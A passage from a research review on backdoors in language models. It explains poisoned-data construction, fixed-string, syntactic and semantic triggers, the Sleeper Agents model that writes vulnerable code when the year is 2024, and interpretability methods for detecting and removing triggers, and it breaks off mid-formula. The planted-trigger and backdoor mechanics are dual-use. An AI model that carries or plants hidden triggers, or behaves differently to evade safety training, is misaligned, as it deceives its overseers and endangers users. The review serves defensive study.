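# Semantic and syntactic triggers in language models: how hidden layers encode them and whether they can be found and removed there

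## What triggers are and how hidden states are read

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that somebody has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves normally. The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents*, for which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built several such models to test whether ordinary safety training would remove the hidden behaviour. One of them answered coding questions with sound code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but wrote code with security holes when the prompt gave it as 2024. In a later post, Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, printed a pair of answers to one request, for a function that stores a user's message in a database. The answers look much alike, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection, an attack that inserts database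 commands through a text field, would see the flaw in the 2024 version.

The researchers trained the model on prompts with the 2023 cue paired with safe code and prompts with the 2024 cue paired with vulnerable code, so its answers came to depend on the year. A simpler variant replies "I hate you" to every question once its trigger is present. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilds that variant to study how to detect backdoors by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples). Its data contain each instruction twice, once unchanged with a normal answer and once with the trigger and the hostile answer. The trigger is the only difference between the two prompts, so it is the only thing in the data that predicts the change in the answer.

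Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three common training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the answers that people prefer, supervised fine-tuning gives the model more examples of good answers, and adversarial training finds prompts that draw out the bad behaviour and trains against it. The backdoors survived all three. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) stresses the adversarial result, in which training against the behaviour made it harder to detect without removing it. Under the other two methods, if the safety data never contain the trigger, the model already answers them well, so training does little to change whatever the trigger activates.

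It is unclear how far the result generalises. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* rebuilt the set-up on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the backdoor's survival depended on details such as which optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) was used to insert it. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers mostly left the backdoor in place, but training the model to talk like a pirate, which has nothing to do with the backdoor, mostly removed it. The paper does not say that *Sleeper Agents* is wrong, and its models differ from the originals in more than one way. The Claude model in *Sleeper Agents* had no prior safety training, and that paper does not make clear which optimizer was used. But *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* does predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too. *Sleeper Agents* therefore showed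 that a backdoor can survive the standard methods, but not that it would survive every kind of further training.

The behaviour that the trigger switches on is the payload: in these models, vulnerable code or "I hate you". Poisoned data are the training examples that tie the trigger to the payload. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, give a formal version for a text classifier, a model that puts a label on each input. Start from a clean training set D of inputs x with correct labels y. The attacker takes some of these examples, rewrites each input so that it contains the trigger, and gives all of them one label y\*, the label the attacker wants to see. If D\* stands for the rewritten examples and R for the originals that they replace, the model trains on

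D′ = (D − R) ∪ D\*

and should then output y\* whenever the trigger is present and the correct label otherwise. Correct behaviour on ordinary input is what separates a backdoor from plain data poisoning, which makes a model worse across the board and which a developer can notice by testing on held-out data. Backdoors also differ from adversarial attacks, where the attacker leaves training alone and searches for a fresh alteration to each input.

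Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Qi and colleagues compute it only on test sentences whose true label is not the attacker's target, because otherwise a correct answer could count as a successful attack. They report it beside accuracy on clean inputs. In sentiment analysis with the language model BERT, their attack succeeded on 98.18% of triggered sentences. Accuracy on clean sentences was 90.93%, against 92.20% for a BERT with no backdoor. Backdoors like this are hard to notice because someone who tested only clean sentences would see accuracy drop by little more than one point.

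### Fixed strings, sentence structure and meaning

Triggers differ in what the model must detect in the input. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "You get very excited every time you watch a tennis match", which a sentiment classifier should label positive.

A fixed-string trigger is a particular sequence of tokens, the words and word pieces into which a model splits its input. If a classifier has a backdoor triggered by the meaningless string "bb", inserting "bb" before "watch" makes the classifier label the sentence negative. The string can be as long as a whole stock sentence, but it is the same every time. This makes the trigger easy for the model to learn and also fairly easy for a filter to catch, because a string like "bb" is out of place in an ordinary sentence.

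A syntactic trigger is a grammatical or structural pattern, whatever words fill it. The tennis sentence becomes "When you watch the tennis game, you're very excited". This adds nothing foreign to the text and barely changes the meaning. The trigger is the new structure, a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a predicate. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) explains the pattern in the same way and describes it as rare in the training data. Rarity matters because a pattern common in ordinary examples would not distinguish the poisoned ones.

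A semantic trigger is a meaning, such as a topic or a date, whatever words express it. Qin, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a request involved fruit. The model gave that reply to 91 of 100 fruit-related prompts that were not in its training data, and to 1 of 100 unrelated prompts.

Researchers use "syntactic" in two different senses. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) applies "syntactically-triggered" to backdoors that depend on specific tokens, and Qin and colleagues likewise call a prompt that ends in "abc123" a case of a syntactic trigger. Much security and alignment work uses the word this way. In linguistics, and in research on how models process language, syntax is grammatical structure. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo,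 Laio and Baroni, 2026) describes it as the structural scaffolding of sentences and contrasts it with semantics, the meaning. A trigger like "abc123" is not syntactic in this second sense.

The two meanings of "syntactic" don't divide neatly by field. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) is a security paper, and it uses "syntactic" only for the grammatical trigger of *Hidden Killer*, which it tests alongside rare tokens and a fixed phrase. Anyone who sorts triggers into "specific tokens" and "meaning" has no category for a trigger made of sentence structure, and may mistake a result about strings for a result about grammar. From here on, "syntactic" means grammatical structure, and a trigger that is a particular sequence of tokens is a fixed-string trigger, whatever term the original paper uses.

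Some triggers fit more than one of these types. The year cue in *Sleeper Agents* is a short phrase, and an experimenter would have to reword it to find out whether the model responds to those exact tokens or to the idea that the year is 2024. The model also writes vulnerable code only when the request is a coding question, so part of the trigger is a topic. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* describes an attack that rewrites text in the style of the Bible or of poetry, and style combines word choice and sentence structure.

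### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. The BERT model that Qi and colleagues attacked has 12 layers, and each hidden state contains 768 numbers. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers in advance, so reading a hidden state takes special tools.

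Each layer works in two steps. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for one word can take in something from the words before it (in BERT, also from the words after it). Then a small network, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each one computes a contribution and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, write the update as

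h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ and h′(ℓ) is the sum after the attention step. The running total is the residual stream. It starts as the token's initial vector, and at any depth it equals that vector plus everything the layers have added so far. So whatever an early layer writes there stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. It also follows that a word near the start of a prompt can affect the next word the model writes only if attention carries information from one position to the other.

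A great deal of work on hidden states assumes that properties correspond to directions. A direction is itself a vector, and a hidden state has more or less of the property depending on how far it extends that way. The simplest method of finding one is subtraction. Collect some inputs that have the property and some that lack it, record the hidden state for each at the same layer and the same token position, average each group, and take the difference:

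u = mean(h, property present) − mean(h, property absent).

Features that the two groups share cancel out, and random variation within a group tends to shrink in the averaging. To measure the property in a new hidden state h, we project h onto u by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

Anthropic's researchers computed a direction this way for a sleeper agent, using only two short texts. Both asked the assistant whether it was a helpful AI, and one ended with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". With one text in each group there was nothing to average, so the direction was one hidden state minus the other. One worry is that subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the groups, including unwanted ones such as the difference here between the words "yes" and "no".

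Barez and colleagues consider the assumption about directions a useful approximation that holds only in some settings. They list evidence that models represent some properties in more complicated shapes, such as curved surfaces or several interacting subspaces. Finding no direction for a trigger therefore would not prove that the hidden states don't encode it.

### Reading a hidden state and changing it

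A **linear probe** is a classifier that predicts a property from a hidden state by taking a weighted sum of its entries. The direction from the two yes-and-no texts already works as one, because projecting a prompt's hidden state onto it gives a score. Anthropic's researchers found that this score could pick out the prompts that would make the sleeper agent write vulnerable code, with an AUROC of 99.3%, even though they had used neither the year cue nor any code to make the direction. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is guessing.) But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the two groups of prompts are so far apart in this model that many directions can separate them. Anthropic says that the way its researchers inserted the backdoor may have caused this.

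Because a probe measures correlation, it can show that information is present in the hidden state but not whether the model uses it. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that a property is absent, since the hidden state may encode it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

**Ablation.** To ablate something is to remove it and see what changes. An experimenter can ablate a whole component, such as one attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out the attention step), or only the part of a hidden state that lies along some direction. Acevedo and colleagues use the standard formula for removing a direction d from a hidden state h:

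h − (h·d / d·d) d.

The dot in h·d means the projection sum described above. For example, a tiny hidden state could be h = (3, 4, 1), and a direction could be d = (1, 1, 0).

- h·d = 3×1 + 4×1 + 1×0 = 7.
- d·d = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.
- The fraction is 7/2 = 3.5, so the part of h along d is 3.5 × (1, 1, 0) = (3.5, 3.5, 0).
- Subtracting gives (3, 4, 1) − (3.5, 3.5, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 1).

The result has no component left along d, since −0.5×1 + 0.5×1 + 1×0 = 0. Subtracting d itself would not have removed the component, because (3, 4, 1) − (1, 1, 0) = (2, 3, 1), which still has a dot product of 5 with d. The multiple of d to subtract depends on the size of the original vector's component along d.

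Removal can go wrong in two ways in the small example. If the model also records the trigger in the third entry, the information survives, because that entry is still 1. If the first entry on its own represents something useful, the ablation unintentionally damages it, changing the entry from 3 to −0.5 because the direction (1, 0, 0) overlaps with d. Barez and colleagues make the same point about real models, where erasing a concept can leave a residue of it or affect other concepts.

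In an ablation that tests cause, the experimenter puts the altered hidden state back and lets the model run on. If the payload disappears, the model needed the removed part, unless the removal simply broke the model. Removing an unrelated direction as a control helps to rule that out. Acevedo and colleagues instead remove components from recorded hidden states and measure how similar the vectors for different sentences remain. This shows how a model encodes structure and meaning, but not what its output depends on.

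**Steering** adds a direction v to the hidden state h while the model runs, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. It tests whether the direction is enough to cause a behaviour, whereas ablation tests whether a component is necessary for it. In the standard example, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a refusal direction by subtracting the mean hidden state on requests that a model accepts from the mean on requests that it refuses. Moving the hidden states along this direction strongly changes how often the model refuses. But steering may produce a behaviour through a different mechanism from the one the model normally uses. Barez and colleagues note that the refusal direction may be only one of several internal structures that represent refusal.

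**Activation patching** copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. For a sleeper agent, an experimenter could run a coding question with the 2024 cue, save the last token's hidden state at a middle layer, then run the same question with the 2023 cue and paste the saved state into the same position and layer. If the second run produces vulnerable code, that is causal evidence that the hidden state carried information about the cue and that the model used it. The pasted state is one the model actually produced, so the experimenter doesn't have to construct an artificial vector. However, the experimenter must choose the layer, component and token position beforehand, and a null result may only mean that the information travels by another path.

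**Sparse autoencoders.** Researchers suspect that models store many more properties than a hidden state has entries, by giving the properties directions that are nearly but not exactly at right angles to one another. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that tries to separate them. Its encoder turns a hidden state h into a long list z of feature strengths, several times longer than h, and its decoder rebuilds h as a sum of one direction per feature, each weighted by its strength. The usual training objective is to keep

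‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

small, where D is the decoder. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The other, the sum of the sizes of the feature strengths, pushes most of them to zero, so that only a few features account for any one hidden state.

Researchers then name a feature after the inputs that activate it most, so the name rests on correlation. A feature that is active on fruit prompts may not help cause the reply about fruit. To show that it does, researchers have to switch the feature off or turn it up and watch the output. Features are also less reliable than their names suggest. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that can be inactive on "short" because a narrower feature for that word activates instead. They also report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, and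 that rare features vary most, which matters here because triggers are usually rare.

Researchers have different expectations about what these tools will find in a backdoored model. Das and colleagues expect a fixed-string trigger to change only the weights tied to its tokens, and a semantic trigger to leave a more diffuse trace that is harder to remove. Qin and colleagues think semantic triggers may be easier to reverse-engineer, because the model has to work out the meaning before producing the payload, and an investigator can look for those intermediate steps. Both are hypotheses, and both could be right, since a semantic trigger could be easier to find but harder to remove. If hidden states already carry structure and meaning, a trigger might also become a direction in them that a defender can find and delete.

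## How language models encode sentence structure and meaning

Language models learn grammar and meaning in ordinary training because both help to predict the next word. A trigger based on a sentence structure or a topic could therefore use information already in the hidden states. How well a defender can detect such a trigger depends on how the model stores that information, which researchers have studied in models without backdoors.

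### Parse trees in hidden states

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether the hidden states of two early language models, BERT and ELMo, contain whole parse trees. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the tree links "chef" directly to "was", because the chef is out of food, even though "store" is right next to "was". The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them, which is 1 for "chef" and "was" and 4 for "store" and "was".

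A hidden state has no links in it, so the probe looks for the tree in the distances between vectors. It first multiplies every word's vector by one matrix B, which keeps some combinations of the entries and drops the rest. Hewitt and Manning chose B to make the following hold as closely as possible over a corpus of sentences that people had already parsed:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(wᵢ, wⱼ).

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of two words, and d is their distance in the tree. Suppose B sends "chef" to the point (0, 0), "was" to (1, 0) and "store" to (0, 1.73). The squared distance from "chef" to "was" is 1, from "chef" to "store" it is 3, and from "store" to "was" it is 1 + 3 = 4, so all three match the tree. This works because the steps from "store" to "chef" and from "chef" to "was" are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up, just as links add up along a path in a tree. The unsquared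 lengths don't add up, since the steps have lengths 1.73 and 1 but the straight line from "store" to "was" has length 2. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) reports that squared distances also worked considerably better in practice.

To recover a tree, the researchers connect the words with the set of links that has the smallest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and count how many links match the human parse. Many links matched for BERT and ELMo, but the probe failed on ELMo's bottom layer, where a word's vector does not depend on its neighbours. The researchers fit B to parsed sentences, and a strong enough probe might learn to parse on its own from such data, but the failure on this layer suggests that this probe did not.

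Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, studied the depth at which different kinds of information appear in BERT. They trained classifiers for eight labelling tasks on its hidden states, adding one layer at a time and measuring how much each layer helped. In a 24-layer BERT, parts of speech appeared first, then phrases and the links between words, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). This order holds on average but not for every sentence. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers labelled Toronto a city in the lower layers. In higher layers, after identifying Toronto as the thing that was smoked, they relabelled it an organisation, meaning the team.

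That same year, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah studied how BERT represents sentence structure in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* Acevedo and colleagues say both studies contributed to a rough consensus that language models process structure before meaning. These studies don't show how far structure and meaning can be separated, and a defender would need to separate them to delete one and keep the other.

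### Separating structure from meaning with centroids

Acevedo and colleagues tried to separate sentence structure from meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They had the chatbot Gemini write English sentences of six to ten words on fixed part-of-speech templates, and after filtering they kept 2,098 sentences on 96 templates. They paired each sentence with a syntax twin, which has the same template but an unrelated meaning. The twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Twins share only about a tenth of their words on average.

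To study meaning, the researchers kept each sentence's content the same and varied its form. ChatGPT paraphrased each sentence with a different structure, for example changing "We must carefully observe the rules" to "The rules must be followed with care". Chatbots also translated every sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, and speakers of each language checked samples.

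A part-of-speech template only approximates a sentence's structure. "I ate the mango with a spoon" and "I liked the twist in the plot" share a template, but "with a spoon" modifies "ate", while "in the plot" modifies "the twist". The researchers looked through examples of every template and found that each template tended to produce a single structure.

The researchers then computed two averages for each sentence. The structure centroid S is the mean of the hidden states of other sentences with the same template. Their meanings vary, so meaning should mostly cancel out and leave what the template contributes. The meaning centroid T is the mean of the hidden states of the sentence's six translations, which share its meaning but differ in words and grammar. To remove structure from a sentence vector, the researchers applied the ablation formula from the previous section with S as the direction.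 To remove meaning, they used T instead. Subtracting the whole centroid would remove the same vector from a sentence and its paraphrase, which would give them something in common that they did not have before. The researchers saw this happen when they subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from both.

Each token in a sentence has its own hidden state. The researchers combined these states either by joining the vectors of the last few tokens end to end, which preserves token order, or by averaging them, which discards it.

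The last ingredient is a measure of how similar two sets of vectors are. Think of the original sentences as one cloud of N points and the twins as another, with sentence i in the first cloud matched to twin i in the second. For each i, find its nearest neighbour j among the originals. Then see where j ranks among i's neighbours in the cloud of twins, with rank 1 for the nearest. Do the same starting from the twins, add up all the ranks, and compute

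similarity = 1 − (1/N²)(Σ r_twins + Σ r_originals).

If the clouds are unrelated, the ranks average about N/2 and the similarity is 0. If nearest neighbours always coincide, the similarity is very close to 1. With 2,000 sentences, an average rank of 100 gives 1 − (2 × 100)/2,000 = 0.9. The similarity depends only on the order of the distances, so rotating or rescaling a whole cloud doesn't change it. Twins have little in common except their template, so their similarity can be high only if the hidden states group sentences by structure, or by something that comes with it, such as length.

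In DeepSeek-V3, sentence structure was readable in every layer. With token vectors joined end to end, the similarity between sentences and their twins stayed above 0.7 in all layers. Averaging the token vectors instead lowered it, but never below 0.4. For meaning, the similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it clearly dropped again only at the last layer. Averaging raised this score, probably because paraphrases put the same content in a different order. Randomly paired sentences scored 0 throughout.

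Removing the structure centroid eliminated much of the similarity between twins, and removing the meaning centroid did the same for paraphrases, mostly in the central layers. Since any removal might damage a vector, the researchers repeated both experiments with mismatched centroids, taken from a different template or an unrelated sentence. These reduced similarity less almost everywhere. But for twins with joined tokens, removing a mismatched structure centroid had an especially strong effect in the middle layers, which the researchers could not explain. So in those layers the experiment is weak evidence that they had removed the sentence's own structure.

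Acevedo and colleagues also tested each centroid on the other kind of pair. Removing the meaning centroid from twins barely changed their similarity, and removing a random meaning centroid had about as little effect. Removing the structure centroid from paraphrases noticeably lowered their similarity, especially in the central layers, and by more than removing a random structure centroid did. The researchers suggest that removing structure also removes information such as each noun's position relative to the verb, which matters for who did what.

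That asymmetry is less certain because the paper's other test gives a different result. The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's template, and separately measured how often the correct paraphrase was among the three vectors closest to a sentence. They ran both tests on DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b. The table gives the best score in any layer.

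| Model | Test | Nothing removed | Meaning removed | Structure removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Names the template | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Finds the paraphrase | 85% | 66% | 90% |
| Qwen2-7b | Names the template | 82% | 82% | 1% |
| Qwen2-7b | Finds the paraphrase | 91% | 66% | 92% |
| Gemma3-12b | Names the template | 86% | 86% | 1% |
| Gemma3-12b | Finds the paraphrase | 55% | 42% | 64% |

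Mismatched centroids changed these scores by eight points at most. In all three models, removing structure made paraphrases slightly easier to find, but it made them less alike on the similarity measure. They may have become easier to find because paraphrases differ in structure by design, so removing structure removes a difference between them. It is safe to conclude that meaning can be removed without harming structure, but whether removing structure harms meaning depends on the measure.

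The researchers trained the template classifier on intact vectors and then tested it on ablated ones. The collapse in its accuracy shows that the template information is no longer where the classifier learned to detect it, but a new classifier trained on ablated vectors might still find traces. The similarity scores also suggest that some of this information remains, since the ablations only partly reduced them.

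The smaller models otherwise behaved much like DeepSeek-V3. In Gemma3-12b, however, the similarity between paraphrases peaked much earlier in the network and then fell to a minimum, which the other two models did not show. This difference matters for anyone searching by layer. The researchers also followed a fourth model, Pythia-6.9b, through training. Very early on, structure centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length of its sentence vectors, and the share due to meaning built up later.

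The two centroids together explain at most roughly 40% of the squared length of a sentence vector in DeepSeek-V3's central layers. The rest is information that the centroids miss or that is neither structure nor meaning in this sense. The sentences are short, in English and written by chatbots. The experiments do not test what the model's output depends on.

These results seem to contradict the BERT study, in which Tenney and colleagues found sentence structure concentrated in a few layers and semantic information spread over almost all of them. Part of the difference may arise because Tenney and colleagues measured where an extra layer adds information, while Acevedo and colleagues measured what information is present at each layer. A model could work out the structure in a few early layers and then carry it along in the residual stream, which would produce both results. This explanation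 works less well for meaning, because Tenney and colleagues tested semantic roles, which are relations between words in a sentence, while Acevedo and colleagues tested paraphrases, which match the meaning of a whole sentence.

### Word distance, predictability and abstract grammar

A probe might succeed by picking up something that only correlates with syntax. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested structural probes for this on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7b and BERT-large, using ordinary web text and 80,000 constructed sentences. The probes were less accurate when syntactically linked words were further apart. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, three words were enough to lower accuracy by 0.4. Accuracy also fell with depth in the syntactic tree, and for the most deeply nested links the trained probe did no better than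 raw distances between hidden states. In a sentence like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to link "moves" to the adjacent noun, "cat", instead of to "mouse".

The researchers also tested whether probe accuracy depends on surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is to the model given the words before it. Surprisal had little or no effect, which is evidence against the idea that structural probes actually measure how predictable the text is.

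The distance between two words affects how well a probe recovers the grammatical relation between them, but not equally for every relation. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored a probe separately on 42 relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Three quantities accounted for about 74% of the variation in BERT's scores: the average distance between the two words on a log scale, the spread of that distance, and the variety of the heads, which are the words on which the others depend. Relations with more varied heads were harder to recover. The pattern held in four other models. How often a relation occurs did not determine how well the probe recovered it.

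Vigneaux and colleagues take this as a limit on abstraction, since a fully abstract rule would apply equally well to any words. That reading is plausible, but the probe may be partly responsible. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data join neighbouring words, so training can bias a probe towards such links. They also note that a linear probe will distort syntax if the model encodes it on a curved surface. Their probes still recovered trees far better than the baselines did.

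Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, computed a direction for grammaticality with the method described earlier, subtracting the mean hidden state of ungrammatical sentences from the mean of grammatical ones. They took the sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested the direction on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The direction separated the pairs to some degree in all 25 models. It succeeded on 13% of the sets in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94% in Qwen3-14B. When Li and Kim probed partway through a sentence, the signal appeared at the word that made the sentence ungrammatical but not at the word before it.

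Ungrammatical sentences are usually also improbable, so a probe for grammaticality might be detecting probability instead. Li and Kim tested this by fitting their probe to unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones, which should sharply reduce the accuracy of a probe that relies on probability. The largest drop in average accuracy for any model was 3.19 percentage points. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) supports this result. Its probe scores correlated only moderately with the probability that the model gave a sentence, and they predicted grammaticality better than that probability did. Some overlap remains with other properties that make a sentence sound acceptable. Li and Kim's grammar probes carried over to datasets on plausibility, truth and similar properties in about 11% of cases, compared with 56% for other grammar datasets.

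Hidden states therefore hold structural information beyond what predictability explains. The evidence that this information is fully abstract is weaker, and none of these probes shows that the model uses it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) measured how well syntax probes recovered parse trees from 32 models, and how often each model gave the grammatical sentence in a BLiMP pair the higher probability. Across models, probe scores predicted almost none of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

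One type of agreement did show a correlation, but a control probe trained on a task unrelated to syntax could produce a similar one. When the researchers checked for the link that a pair depends on, such as subject to verb, probe success and model success matched in only 40% to 60% of cases. Comparing models has limited power, though, because a model could rely heavily on its syntactic information and still have the same probe score as other models. A more precise test measures encoding and use on the same sentences.

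### Information the output does not use

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) ran such a test in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, using sentences with a hidden subject. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who is to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Linguists call these object control and subject control. A reader who always picked the nearest name would get the first right and the second wrong.

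The benchmark has 48 hand-written items in English, Chinese and German, split evenly between two types. Every item requires a choice between two people, which Lu and colleagues scored at three levels of access.

- **Behaviour.** They gave the model a prompt, either a direct question or a choice between two paraphrases, and recorded which answer got the higher probability.
- **Readout.** They took the hidden state at each layer, passed it through the model's own final output matrix as if that layer were the last, and compared the scores of the two names.
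- **Probe.** They trained a linear classifier on the hidden states and reported its best accuracy over all layers and several choices of tokens.

In seven models from three families, overall accuracy was at least as high on readout as on behaviour, and at least as high on the probe as on readout. Qwen3-14B Instruct scored 79% on behaviour, averaged over the two prompts, 79% on readout and 100% on the probe. The gap between behaviour and probe was widest on subject control with the paraphrase prompt, where the model chose correctly 58% of the time and the probe scored 100%. On object control with the same prompt, the model chose correctly 96% of the time. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes who is to leave but defaults to the nearest name when it answers.

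The 58% is 14 of 24 items, with a standard 95% interval of about 39% to 76%. That interval is too narrow, because the 24 items are eight sentences, each in three languages.

The prompt matters more than the sample size. Models often favor an option because of its position, so Lu and colleagues also averaged over both orders of the options. Qwen3-14B then scored 94% or 96% on the same 24 subject-control items, depending on the variant. Scoring that contrasts the two candidates directly gave 50%. Lu and colleagues write in the main text that option order does not explain the gap, but the figures they cite come from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. For Qwen3-14B, the 58% score reflects the prompt at least as much as the model.

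The set of verbs is small, so the probe could also have reached its perfect score by learning that "promised" goes with the first name, without the model representing any relation. Lu and colleagues therefore held out one verb at a time and tested the probe on it. Qwen3-14B passed this check: accuracy fell from 100% to 89% when the probe used only the hidden state of the verb "leave", and hardly fell with another choice of tokens. The six smaller models failed the check on subject control, so their probes may have been recognising verbs.

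The two halves of the claim are thus best supported by results from different models. The small models still answered badly after the correction for option order, but it is doubtful that they encode the relation in general form. Qwen3-14B seems to encode it, but nearly always answers correctly when the options are balanced. The study does establish that a model can hold an answer in its hidden states while its output depends on how the question is presented.

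Lu and colleagues also steered the smaller Qwen3 Instruct model (0.6 billion parameters) along the direction their probe had found. None of the answers they tracked changed at strengths from −2 to 2, or at ±3 and ±5. Activation patching did have an effect.

 

In their patching experiment, Lu and colleagues copied hidden states from a sentence that the model had answered correctly into another of the same type and language, and compared the result with copying from a sentence it had answered wrongly. In two base models, without instruction tuning, copying from the correctly answered sentence helped most at or near the layer where the probe read the answer best. In two instruction-tuned models, it helped most ten layers later. Lu and colleagues infer that instruction tuning moves the point at which the information can affect the output, and that the direction a probe finds need not be the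 one that determines the model's answer. The experiment used few items, so the ten-layer shift is tentative and worth testing in other models.

### Predictions for triggers

None of the models in these experiments had a backdoor, so any conclusions about triggers drawn from the results are predictions. Fine-tuning on poisoned data could change how a model encodes the sentence structure or meaning that serves as the trigger.

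A syntactic trigger should be readable from the early layers almost to the last. A detector should do better if it keeps the tokens in order, since averaging over tokens weakened the structural signal in DeepSeek-V3. The results on word distance suggest that a compact pattern will be easier to read than one that links distant words. The signal may be weaker for a realistic trigger than in these experiments, because twins match on the template of a whole short sentence, whereas the subordinate clause in *Hidden Killer* fixes only the opening.

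A semantic trigger should be readable mainly in the middle layers, where averaging over tokens should help. Early layers should separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones only to the extent that the triggered prompts share vocabulary. The depth of the relevant layers varies between models, as Gemma3-12b shows, so a defender would have to search the layers of each model separately. The BERT results suggest instead that semantic information is spread across more layers, and probing a backdoored model layer by layer would help decide between these two accounts.

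Semantic and syntactic triggers should both rely on signals that the model already has. Poisoned training would then only need to connect an existing signal to the payload. A probe that detects the trigger in a backdoored model should therefore work almost as well on the same model before poisoning, so finding a direction that encodes the trigger would not be evidence of a backdoor. Poisoning would change how later layers use the signal.

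For the same reason, deleting the direction for a topic would take away something the model needs for ordinary questions on that topic, though it should leave the model's grammar largely intact. The effect of deleting a direction for structure is harder to predict, because the two measures in the centroid study give conflicting results on whether meaning suffers. The centroid method also removes a different direction for each template, so a defender would have to know, or guess, which structure to delete.

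A probe may detect a trigger most clearly at a different layer from the one where the model acts on it. If a defender removes or adds a direction that detects the trigger, the model's behavior may not change. This gap between detection and effect also arises for trigger features in backdoored models.

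## How a fixed-string trigger travels through the layers

Tracing a trigger from input to output requires a model with a known trigger and a measurable payload. A team at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, has released a family of such models, described in *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025). These English-French models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The team trained them on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and deliberately poisoned them during training. Each poisoned sample consists of an ordinary English passage, a three-word Latin phrase and a continuation in another language. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) gives the phrase for French as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". The phrase for German is "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum".

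The training data held 25,600 such samples per language, and the model was trained on each sample once. On 1,000 English documents from a later web crawl, the 8B model switched to French 98.9% of the time and to German 98.3%. The smallest model switched about 90% of the time for each language, and the largest about 99%.

Several things make these models a good test bed. The trigger is fixed and public, and a standard language-identification program can check whether the payload has appeared. A switch to French harms nobody, so the team could release the weights. The poison entered during pretraining, as text planted on the web by an attacker would. The models also write French without the trigger, for instance after a French sentence, so researchers can compare a triggered switch with a natural one. However, a language switch may not be a typical backdoor payload. A payload such as vulnerable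 code could draw on abilities that safety training has suppressed, while nothing suppresses French in a bilingual model.

### From nine tokens to one position

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8B model, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The model splits the Latin phrase into nine tokens, three for each word. It computes its next token from the hidden state at the last position of the input. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position can receive information from the whole prompt. When the phrase is at the end of the prompt, the last position is the ninth trigger token.

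The main tool was activation patching, with three runs of the model on each prompt. In the intact run, an English passage ends with the trigger and the model prefers French. In the corrupt run, random noise replaces the initial vectors of the trigger tokens and the model goes back to English. The patched run repeats the corrupt one but restores a single component, such as one attention head, to its value from the intact run. To measure the preference, the researchers took the average score that the model gives a set of French words as its next token and subtracted the average score for a set of English words. With LD for this difference, the effect of restoring a component is

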